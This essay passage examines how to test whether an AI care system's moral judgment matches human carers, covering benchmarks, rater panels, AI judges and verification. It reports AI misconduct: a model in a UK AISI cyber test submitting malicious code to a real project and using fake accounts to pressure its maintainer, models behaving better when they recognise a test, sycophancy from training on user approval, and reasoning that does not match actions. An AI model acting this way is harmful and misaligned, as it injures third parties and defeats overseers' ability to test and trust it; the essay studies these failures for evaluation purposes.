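Testers can have experts write down beforehand what a good answer should contain, instead of asking them which answer they prefer. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) used this method to build *MoReBench*, the collection of dilemmas that Zhu and Lazar later reused. They recruited 53 people with a doctorate or professional experience related to moral philosophy, 83% of them from the United States, Britain or Canada. These experts wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas and weighted each one from −3 ("critically detrimental") to +3 ("critically important"). A second expert reviewed each list.

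For the woman in the chair, a list might give +3 to an answer that mentions the two hours without movement, +2 to one that weighs her dislike of fuss against the risk, and −3 to one that recommends waiting until morning. The list doesn't have to specify whether phoning the daughter or calling an ambulance is right. To check that the lists didn't favor one conclusion, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in the same 30 cases. The two sets of answers scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55.

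AI models did rather badly by this measure. The researchers scored the reasoning that 14 models wrote before answering. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 48% of those about weighing competing considerations. Within some model families, the smallest model scored highest, perhaps because it wrote more and so mentioned more of the listed points.

But falling short of an ideal checklist doesn't show that a model is worse than a philosopher, because philosophers fall short of it too. The experts tried to write good answers of their own, and these averaged only a little over half of the maximum score of 1. Their answers were about 500 words long and covered only 30 cases, so we can't compare them directly with the models' working.

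Zhu and Lazar thought that the checklists explained much of the models' poor showing. Leading models' own checklists had covered most of the philosophers' points, but the same models' essays scored much lower against the philosophers' checklists. Zhu and Lazar paired philosophers' criteria with models' criteria that made much the same point, then checked whether the same essay met both. Across 5,181 pairs, the essays met the model's criterion 89.4% of the time and the philosopher's 81.4% of the time. The philosophers had often added a condition, such as requiring the essay to do something "honestly", or had put two requirements into one criterion.

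*MoReBench* instructed its experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 published criteria against this requirement and rewrite those that failed. They then had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the new versions. This process changed 44% of the criteria. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained at least 16.8 points.

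This is good evidence that the wording of a checklist can move a score by almost 20 points, but weaker evidence that the models deserved the higher score. Suppose a philosopher had written "weighs her dislike of fuss against the risk of a stroke and says which matters more tonight", and the rewrite asked only whether the answer considers her wishes. Nearly any model would pass the second version, including one that never decides anything. The general version may follow the instructions better, but the original tests more of what a carer has to do. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, above the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2 and close to Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2. The test may be too easy, as when small models wrote their own checklists.

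AI systems also did most of the judging. An OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, decided whether a model's checklist captured each of the philosophers' points. GPT-5.4 decided which criteria matched and which needed rewriting. Zhu and Lazar chose it for the rewriting because it was the strictest of three AI judges, so it presumably found more to rewrite. It also helped count the points that appeared only in a model's list or only in the philosophers' list. By that count, GPT-5.4's own lists had 4.44 times as many unique points as the philosophers' lists, the highest ratio of the 11 models, with Claude Opus 4.6 next at 2.88. GPT-5.4's lists may have been the most thorough, but a judge that favored its own work would have produced the same pattern.

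Zhu and Lazar concede that they can't say whether the models' essays are better or worse than a human's, because they didn't have people do the same task. So the same philosophers' work supports a pessimistic verdict in one study and an optimistic one in the other, and neither study shows whether the models meet the human-level standard.

### One system, two panels

The mix of people on a panel can matter as much as the wording of a checklist. Say a care system is quick to phone the family. Relatives like this and prefer its answers to a nurse's 65% of the time. Older people living alone prefer its answers only 40% of the time, since many of them would rather the nurse left them in peace. (These figures are invented.) If w is the share of relatives on the panel, the system's overall share is 65w + 40(1 − w), or 40 + 25w percent:

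| Relatives | Older people | Choices for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% |
| 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 30% | 70% | 47.5% |

If the system has to win at least half the choices, it passes with a panel that is half relatives and fails with one that is 30% relatives, even if each group's preferences stay the same. A non-inferiority margin lowers the share of relatives needed to pass, but the result still depends on who is on the panel. With a 5-point margin and a large enough test, the system passes whenever relatives make up more than a fifth of the panel. A developer who recruits raters online will probably get few people in their eighties, and may get a favorable result without intending to.

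Testers can partly fix this by reporting each group's ratings separately. The hospital would then see that most of the people who will live with the system prefer the nurse. It would still have to decide how much their preference counts, and a larger panel wouldn't help because the groups want different things.

How often groups differ this much is unclear. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared paid crowdworkers with screened experts who judged the same pairs of AI answers, mostly on subjects other than ethics. Even when each group was unanimous, the two groups picked opposite winners in 9.2% of cases. Many of these disagreements canceled out, and both groups ranked the six models in the same order. Switching groups changed a model's overall share of wins by at most about two to three points. That would matter only to a system close to the pass mark, but a hospital also cares about individual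 cases, where the choice of raters made more difference.

Some evidence suggests that raters' age and gender matter less than expected. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that 550 raters, mostly in the United States and Britain, made similar choices across every demographic group the researchers recorded. Wider samples may show more variation, since Japanese and American judgments of robots differ. A rater's role may matter more than her age. For example, a woman of fifty may answer differently as a daughter than she would after a month of being looked after herself.

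People also disagree within groups. In one experiment in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), an average of about 73% of raters agreed on which of two pieces of moral reasoning was better. With two options, the lowest possible figure is 50%. Two panels of five such raters could easily reach opposite verdicts on many of the pairs.

### Experts, the public or the people affected

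The case for experts is that some people are better at moral questions. Schuster and Kilov quote the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued that somebody who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has time to think, should reach sound conclusions more often than somebody who doesn't. The studies of emotional support fit this, since clinically trained raters noticed things others missed. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) also found that crowdworkers gave higher marks than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. The crowdworkers' agreement with the experts was mostly poor, with a median of 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

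But those experts had training in a particular skill, with definitions that other people could learn and check. Moral philosophers disagree about individual cases, principles and what morality is. If a hospital picks the philosophers whose judgment it trusts, it has already decided what counts as good judgment. Kilov and colleagues also found that their raters judged people without philosophical training to reason about new cases roughly as well as professional philosophers. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, a 2026 study of expert evaluation, treats disagreement between experts as part of what researchers need to understand, and warns that a majority vote can erase it. If six philosophers would respect the woman's wishes and five would call for help, testers should report the split, because reporting only the majority view would leave out nearly half the experts.

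Some people hope that a large enough crowd can replace experts, but this works only if its members tend to be right. The argument goes back to a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and a bigger panel does even worse. Schuster and Kilov imagine a society that glorifies youth and mistakenly believes it is right to endanger the old to protect the young. A panel from that society would confidently approve a care system that neglected old people, and without an answer key the testers couldn't tell that the panel's members were usually wrong.

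The public may have another claim to sit on the panel, one that doesn't depend on its judgments being right. Schuster and Kilov distinguish two kinds of reason for accepting a decision one disagrees with. One is that whoever made it probably knows better, as with a surgeon. The other is that it came from a fair political process. A voter can have good reason to accept the policy that won an election even if she thinks it is morally wrong.

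Ratings don't obviously provide this second kind of reason either. Voters in a referendum on whether past drug use should affect someone's place on a transplant list can debate the policy first, and they know what they are voting for. People who label hundreds of separate cases do neither. Schuster and Kilov make this argument about training AI systems, but it seems to apply to testing them too. Someone who preferred answer A to answer B in ten unlabeled letters hasn't voted to let a machine decide when to call ambulances, and might strongly object to being treated as if they had.

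In the example, I think the people affected have at least as strong a claim to be heard as the experts, because an old woman knows better than a philosopher what it is like when strangers keep coming to the door.

She also suffers most of the harm if the system gets the balance wrong, but being affected doesn't make someone impartial. If the daughter rates advice about her quarrel with her brother, she may well prefer the reply that takes her side, as people did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Nobody has asked her brother, who is also affected, to rate the advice.

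These arguments support different raters for different questions. Nurses can say whether an answer missed a sign of a stroke. Older people and their relatives can say how much intrusion the extra safety is worth. Neither group can settle what to do when the two disagree, but Schuster and Kilov suggest that an accountable official might. We accept many decisions by unelected officials, such as restrictions on smoking, because elected bodies oversee those officials and they can give reasons that other people can challenge. Under the same conditions, a care regulator could choose the panel, name its members and defend the choice. The regulator could then treat the ratings as evidence rather than votes.

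### Training on the same approval

Even a well-chosen panel has a problem if the developer trained the system to please people like its members. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. The developer uses these choices to build a second model that predicts what people will prefer, and trains the first model to score well with it. In a blinded test, similar people then say which answers they prefer.

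Suppose a rating is the sum of an answer's moral quality and its appeal, meaning whatever else raters like about it. A nurse's answers have a quality of 60 and an appeal of 5. An AI's answers start with a quality of 55 and the same appeal, so the nurse wins 65 to 60. If training raises the appeal of the AI's answers to 15 without changing their quality, the AI wins 70 to 65. Blinding the raters or adding more of them doesn't prevent this, because they do prefer the AI's answers.

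*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the update's release in April 2025, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The released model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout finished.

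User approval helped train the model and then helped it pass testing. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the thumbs-up data may not have been the only cause of the problem, and the company's usual tests also failed to catch it. But the case shows how a test based on user approval can miss a fault that training on user approval may have encouraged.

Defenders of these tests can reply that humans learn to please as well. A newspaper wouldn't keep an advice columnist whom readers disliked, so Appiah's replies have also been selected, in a way, for approval. They can add that training on ratings does no harm where people approve of good advice for good reasons. Both points are fair, but a columnist gets a few letters from readers each week, whereas a developer can adjust a model to millions of ratings. A small weakness in raters' judgment therefore influences the model much more than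 the same weakness in readers would influence a columnist.

Testers can check whether raters favor flattery by including cases where the person asking is clearly in the wrong, with one reply that says so kindly and another that flatters. If the raters prefer the flattering reply, their approval isn't evidence of good moral judgment in such cases. Testers can also use raters and questions that weren't used in training. A developer that later trains on the results will need new raters and questions for its next test.

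### AI systems as raters

Human panels are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have AI systems do the rating. The evidence on whether this works is mixed. Chi and colleagues found that two AI judges agreed substantially with clinically trained raters about when a reply endorsed the user's account, which ordinary raters often missed. Jha, by contrast, found that three AI judges agreed with crowdworkers more than with experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. One possible reason, which Jha hasn't tested, is that developers train models mostly on crowdworkers' preferences.

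The tasks may explain part of the difference. Chi and colleagues gave their judges a detailed list of behaviors, and the judges first had to say whether each one was present. Jha's judges had to say which of two answers was better. When Jha swapped the order of the answers, the judges reversed their preference in 24% to 45% of cases. When Jha changed only one judge's reply format, that judge gave the same verdict on just 47% of 500 items.

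AI judges may also share the preferences of the systems they rate. The language models that strongly preferred GPT-5's alternatives to human ones seemed to do so. A hospital that lets an AI decide which answer is morally better is also already trusting an AI's moral judgment, which the test was supposed to justify. It is safer to give an AI judge questions that people can check. For example, an AI can report whether an answer mentions that the woman hasn't moved for two hours, and a nurse can read a sample of the answers to check the AI's reports.

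## From good answers to a decision to deploy

Even with a good panel, honest blinding and a sensible margin, a blinded test yields only ratings of answers. The care company has to decide whether to put the system in people's flats. To get from the ratings to that decision, it has to reason roughly like this:

1. On the test cases, raters found the system's answers no worse than a carer's.
2. Its answers would also be no worse on the cases that come up in the job.
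3. It arrives at those answers in a way that will keep working when circumstances change.
4. It acts on its answers about as reliably as a carer does.
5. So its conduct in the job will be no worse than a carer's, and the company may use it.

The test supports only the first of these. Each of the others needs its own evidence comparing the machine with carers, because carers also do worse on the job than on paper. A machine that beats a carer on the test can still do worse on the job if its performance drops more. For example, a machine that gets 92 percent of the test cases right and drops 10 points on the job ends up below a carer who gets 90 percent right and drops 4. Many studies show that AI moral judgment gets worse under realistic conditions, but they usually don't measure how much human judgment gets worse too.

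### Cases that nobody has tidied up

Test cases usually identify the morally relevant facts for the reader. One might read, "An elderly woman who dislikes fuss has not moved for two hours and may have had a stroke." A system monitoring her flat would instead receive a series of events: kettle on at 1:10, radio off at 1:45, sits down at 2:00, cat goes out, heating at 21 degrees, cup on the floor at 2:20. The cup may be the only sign that anything is wrong, and the system has to notice it before it can reason about it.

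*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Sixty-six used fixed cases, and only one required a model to pick out what mattered from raw information. Three tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more before judging. In the flat, finding out more is often the best first move, since the system can speak to the woman and see whether she answers.

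*Discerning What Matters* compared language models with humans on tidy and untidy moral cases. In the first experiment, six models and a group of lay people responded to 12 cases from published collections. Raters then compared the responses in pairs on five skills, such as picking out the morally important features of a case and weighing them. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five. The second experiment used 12 new stories that mixed the important features with irrelevant details and had no morally loaded words to point them out. On these stories, three of the six models did significantly worse than the humans at picking out the important features.

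The researchers report their results as log-odds. Converted into the share of comparisons that a model would win against the human answer, the results for this skill look like this:

| Model | Tidy cases | Untidy cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
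| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

A hospital that tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the tidy cases would have concluded that it was slightly better than people at moral judgment. The models' weakness was mostly in noticing the relevant features. Claude and Gemini were also worse than the humans at weighing those features, but no model was significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion.

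Because people answered the same untidy cases, this comes close to measuring x − y. However, the human answers were the best of about five for each case, so a model could do worse than them and still match an ordinary person. Untidiness also may not have caused the drop. The tidy cases had been published, so the models may have seen them in training. GPT-4o rewrote the new stories and was then tested on them, which may have helped it. A buyer can partly ignore these doubts, since published, tidy cases would have made some models look too good whatever the reason. But all six models are now old, and their mixed results give little basis for predicting how a current one would do.

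### Foul smells and expert opinions

Irrelevant details can also change a judgment. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put unrelated short stories before moral questions. For example, a story about a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell might come before a question about whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

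They report that such material can shift models' judgments by over 30%. That figure comes from one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, which became more than 30 percentage points less likely to choose the decent option in clear-cut cases after an unpleasant story. But pleasant and neutral stories also made this model worse. Across all the models, an unpleasant story did at most a little over 10 points more damage than a neutral one, so most of the 30-point drop came from adding a story of any kind. The judgments of GPT-4.1, by far the most capable model in the study, hardly changed in most of the tests.

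Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and two of them became more sensitive to it. Letting a model reason first reduced the effect without removing it. The reasoning of one model, Qwen3 4B, suggests why. After a story about a dirty roommate, it inferred that the user might be in a bad mood and predicted what somebody in that mood would probably do, when it should have judged what was right.

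People may be no steadier than the models. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though critics dispute how sound such experiments are. This study didn't give people the same stories and questions as the models, so we don't know how much their answers would shift. A hospital could find out fairly cheaply by having its nurses read a description of a foul smell before half the test cases.

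Pressure from other people is harder to dismiss as irrelevant, because other people are sometimes right. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models questions with two possible answers, with and without a message that experts or most people favored one of them. The message included no reasons. On factual questions, the models gave up a wrong answer 40.2% of the time when the message favored the right one, and gave up a right answer 31.8% of the time when it favored the wrong one. On moral questions, the two figures were almost the same, at 36.8% and 37.1%.

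Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish good pressure from bad on moral questions. But before any pressure, the models matched the moral answer key only 50.3% of the time, about the same as a coin flip. If a model's answers are unrelated to the key, those that match it by chance are no better founded than the rest, and there is no reason for the model to stick to them more firmly. Even GPT-4o scored only 48.6%, which suggests that something may be wrong with the questions or the key.

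The rates at which the models gave way are still informative. GPT-4o abandoned a matching answer 13.1% of the time under misleading pressure, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so 68.2% of the time. A blinded test that collects one answer per case would miss this difference. The system might correctly advise the daughter to drive over, then reverse its advice when she replies that a doctor friend says old people sleep all afternoon. An instruction to judge independently cut how often the models gave way by more than half, but it also made them about equally resistant to correction.

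This study had no human comparison either, but Kim and Flanigan cite a 2025 paper by Vanessa Cheung and colleagues, who found that language models show amplified human biases in moral decisions. One is treating harm from doing nothing as less bad than harm from acting, which would favor waiting in the case of the flat. Another is sensitivity to the phrasing of a yes-or-no question. A system that leaned towards "no" might advise against calling an ambulance if the daughter asked "Should I call?" and against waiting if she asked "Should I wait?"

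### The same verdict, different motives

A machine can also agree with people about every case in a test and still interpret those cases differently. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups of 125 and 742 people had rated the doctor's character and motives, and five language models did the same.

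The models broadly reproduced the human ranking of the doctor's character across the four versions. Their correlations with the smaller group were between 0.90 and 0.95, but each was calculated from only four averages. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.92 even though it rated the doctor who kept quiet and the one who went to the newspaper almost identically.

The motives matched much less well. The table shows how average ratings on a six-point scale changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet:

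| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wish to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought better of the doctor for reporting, but they rated reporting as no kinder than not reporting, and somewhat more hostile. Every model rated reporting as kinder. People also thought less of a doctor they suspected of wanting to harm a colleague, and this link was weaker in four of the five models.

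The doctor is fictional, so there is no fact about the motives for the models or people to get wrong. The models may be naive, or people may be cynical. The human-level bar allows a model's judgment to differ from a human's as long as it is no worse, and these results don't show that the models' judgment was worse.

They do weaken the inference from tested cases to new ones. Suppose a neighbor phones the care company to say that the daughter never visits. Neighbors who do this are usually worried, so both a carer and the system would take the report seriously. But if he has been quarreling with the daughter over a parking space, a carer might suspect spite, while a system that reads nearly every such report as concern might not. If two reports in a hundred are spiteful, the system could miss both and still look almost perfect, because it would agree with the carer on the other 98.

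Testers can look for this by keeping the act the same and changing the motive, then checking whether the system's judgment changes as a sensible person's would. Asking the system to explain itself is a weaker check because, as Wu and Dreher note, the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that shaped its answer. People's explanations have the same weakness, though a company usually knows more about its carers' past behavior.

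### What a model says and what it does

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack by having it retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was deliberately on, the usual cyber safeguards were off, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

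Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the situation in a simulation and asked the model about it. The model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. In its reasoning, it often concluded that the targets were simulated, on grounds that didn't support this. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

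A blinded test of moral judgment would have recorded the model's direct answer, "This would harm real people." That answer is correct, and a panel would have rated it highly, but the rating would not have helped predict what the model did next.

One reply is that the model made a factual mistake rather than a moral one, because it believed that nobody real was involved. But Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that when the incident first became public, AISI's researchers were unsure how far the model had believed this. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right for a care system too. A carer who ignores a cry for help because she has persuaded herself that it came from the television has made more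 than a factual mistake.

The incident shows that one of the most capable models available at the time could give good answers and still behave badly, even where the right answer was not difficult. It does not show that a care system would behave this way, since the test was about hacking, with the safeguards off, and a model in a flat has a very different task.

People also do things they would condemn if asked about them. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, 26 of the 40 men in the best-known version gave what they believed were electric shocks up to the highest level, because an experimenter told them to continue. Nearly everyone who only heard a description of the experiment said they would have stopped. The proper comparison for Mythos 5 would be human security testers doing the same exercise and answering the same questions. A professional who acted against outsiders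 in nine of 43 jobs would soon be fired, so the human rate on this task is probably much lower, but a human tester would also find it easier to tell which targets were real.

For care work, the comparison depends on how often each side acts on its moral judgments. Suppose carers identify the right action in 92% of cases and take it 90% of the time when they do, while the system identifies it in 95% of cases but then takes it only 85% of the time. If neither ever does the right thing by accident, carers act rightly in about 83% of cases and the system in about 81%, even though the system identifies the right action more often.

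Testers could watch what a system does instead of asking it, but models can sometimes recognize a test. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the same scenario, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The difference matters to a buyer because a model that recognizes tests can look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share b of the cases it takes to be real, recognizes a test with probability t, and always behaves well when it does. Testers will then see misbehavior in only b(1 − t) of cases. If b is 5% and t is 90%, they will see it in one case in 200, although the model misbehaves in one in 20 of the cases it takes to be real.

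Carers also behave better on inspection day, but an inspector can ask residents and colleagues what happens on other days. Nobody has seen a new system work outside tests, so testers have to blind the raters and also keep the system from telling a test apart from the job.

### Is good behavior enough?

This bears on an older dispute about whether any test of behavior can show that a machine acts morally. Einar Bohn's *The Moral Turing Test* argues that passing such a test is sufficient to show this. Diane Proudfoot objected later in 2024 in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test*, and Bohn replied in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

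The natural argument on Bohn's side is that we can judge people only by their behavior, too. A nurse's colleagues conclude that she is a good nurse from what she says and does over several years, without inspecting her brain to find out whether she acts from kindness. It seems unfair to demand more from a machine that behaves as well.

Whether this works depends on how behavior is supposed to show anything. Proudfoot describes three answers philosophers have given for Turing's original test. One, behaviorism, holds that thinking is nothing more than behaving as if you think. If the same were true of acting morally, the test would have to cover the machine's behavior, and the Mythos 5 case shows that a machine's answers can be a poor sample of its behavior.

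Others treat success in Turing's game as evidence that the machine can imitate, or even duplicate, the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. On this view, passing a moral test is also only evidence, which a different pattern of motives or a bad act can outweigh. It is weaker evidence for a model than for a nurse. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, notes that a model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints instead of one stable one. Colleagues who have watched a nurse for years can assume that the nurse's moral viewpoint will be the same tomorrow. A new instruction from the company may change a model's viewpoint, so the test result applies only to the version and instructions that the testers used.

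The remaining view is Proudfoot's own reading of Turing. Wheeler (2020) explains in *Deceptive Appearances* that Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept", and Proudfoot takes him to mean that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how we respond to it. This is at least plausible for intelligence, but it would be alarming for morality, because a system that neglected old people would count as moral wherever the raters didn't mind.

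Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that any pattern of outputs could be enough. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and picks one partly at random. Keshet argues that this is not choosing, that reasons don't guide the outputs, and that the model isn't committed to them as a person is to a promise. A functionalist would reply that a brain is also a mechanism, and that what matters is whether the mechanism plays the role that reasons play in us. Keshet considers and rejects this reply.

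The care company doesn't have to wait for them to agree, because whether something acts morally doesn't settle whether it is worth using. A smoke alarm is worth installing even though it doesn't act morally, and a person who does act morally can still be very bad at the job. If Keshet is right, though, the system can't take responsibility for its decisions, so somebody else will have to.

### Checking the design instead

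In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue that comparison with humans is the wrong starting point. A test based on imitation rewards a machine for seeming moral, which invites deception. A machine can also pass even if it reasons poorly or does less good than it could. For example, a system whose sensors can tell a faint from a nap might pass by doing only as well as a human carer who can't tell the difference.

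The last complaint applies more strongly to the moral Turing test than to the comparative version, which allows the machine to be better than the human. But it also applies to the human-level bar, since "no worse" requires only parity. The complaint about deception applies to all three, because a developer can train a system to win comparisons without improving its conduct.

Arnold and Scheutz propose verification. Engineers would design the system to represent its norms explicitly and reason from them transparently, with that reasoning reliably determining its actions. Inspectors could then check the process instead of guessing at it from a sample of answers.

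This is realistic for a simple program. Suppose the care system used five yes-or-no facts: whether the woman has moved in the last two hours, whether she answers the loudspeaker, whether it is night, whether somebody is with her and whether she has fallen recently. A nurse could go through all 32 combinations in an afternoon and say what should happen in each. If the program follows the resulting table, the company knows in advance what the program will do in each case.

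A language model offers nothing like this. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible sequences of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but even the sensible ones are too many to check. A mathematical proof can cover huge numbers of cases without listing them, but it needs an exact statement of what the program should do, and nobody has one for "respects her wishes within reason". The model's norms, if it has any, are spread across billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

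A model's reasoning doesn't reliably determine what the model does, so reading it isn't a dependable shortcut to the same end. Kim and Flanigan sorted 250 pieces of moral reasoning from cases where a model had given in to misleading pressure. In 16%, the reasoning reached the answer in the key, but the model then gave the other one. In nearly all the rest, the pressure had affected the reasoning itself, so a reader would have found an argument leading to the final answer and might not have noticed what was wrong with it. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly warn that the invalid justifications they found could make models harder to monitor.

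Engineers can still verify part of a system. The language model could listen, talk to the woman and report the five facts, while the 32-line table decides whom to phone. The table's rules hold whatever the model says. This design gives up a good deal of judgment, because the table can't take into account that she is sulking today after an argument. It also depends on the model to report the facts correctly. If the model mistakes a voice on the radio for her answer, the table will apply its rules to a false report and produce the wrong decision.

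The demand for verification makes up for how little we know about the ways machines go wrong. A defender of the human-level bar may object that no carer could pass it, since nobody can read a carer's norms off a table either. But we know a fair amount about how carers go wrong. They get tired and take shortcuts, and training, supervision and the threat of dismissal developed around those faults. They rarely decide that the people in front of them aren't real. The demand could reasonably relax as we learn more about how machines fail.

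### What to add to the bar

If full verification isn't feasible for language models, the company can still add requirements to the standard to cover some of what a blinded test leaves out. These requirements differ in which step they support and in the resources they take.

Absolute limits on grave wrongs are more dependable when they don't rely on the system's judgment. AISI concluded from its incident that test environments must prevent harm regardless of whether the models "behave as expected", and it no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests. In the flat, the company could let the system phone the daughter, a nurse and the ambulance service, but give it no way to contact anyone else or cancel a call that a person has made. These restrictions would rule out whole classes of bad acts without changing how the system reasons.

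Restricting the system's actions doesn't protect the woman when it fails to act, and in her case the gravest wrong is to leave her there. To prevent that, the company needs a rule that works without the model, such as a timer that alerts a nurse if nobody has heard from the woman for three hours. Some of those alerts will wake her from a nap, so setting the time limit means weighing safety against respect, and the company has to do this in advance for everyone.

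Tests of conduct check whether a system acts as well as it answers. An example from before the July incident is *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which found no confirmed sabotage in four models, though models frequently refused to do the work. AISI says that finding out whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance is a "significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what it can do. For a care system, testers could fit out a flat with an actor in the chair and give the system a reason to behave badly, for instance by telling it that the company wants fewer call-outs this month. Under that pressure, a system that writes well about dignity may wait too long to call for help. Carers should take the same test, since managers put the same pressure on them.

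The system may recognize that a staged flat is a test. Monitored trials avoid that problem by using the job itself. At first, the system could run silently beside the carers and record what it would have done, so that it and the carers face the same messy cases. This checks its answers but not its conduct, because no one acts on what it records. Later, it could act while a nurse watches and can step in.

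Trials are slow to show how a system handles emergencies, where failures matter most. If a system handles n independent emergencies without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. To rule out a failure rate above 5% with that confidence, the company would need about 60 emergencies in a row without a failure. If a thousand flats produce 20 emergencies a year, that takes three years. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model. The cases also may not be independent, since copies of one model share their mistakes. In the meantime, the company can count near misses and smaller errors if someone records them.

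Monitoring should cover the system's actions as well as its explanations. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team discovered the July incident by noticing unusual transfers of data out of its research systems. The equivalent in care would be an unexplained fall in calls to one client's family.

Holding a named party accountable gives that party a reason to run the trials properly and to switch the system off when they go badly, though it doesn't directly improve the system's judgment. Accountability also fits several views in this dispute. Keshet thinks that a language model can't bear responsibility at all, and Shaw and colleagues conclude from their results that responsibility should shift to the people who design, deploy and use these systems. People seem to judge a robot differently once they hear about its engineers.

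The person named as responsible for the system must be able to do the job. If the system makes ten decisions a day in each of a thousand flats, a nurse who spent thirty seconds on each decision would need 83 hours to review a single day. She could instead read a sample, along with every case where the system waited and somebody later came to harm. If she has neither the time to do that nor the authority to turn the system off, naming her only determines who will be blamed when something goes wrong.
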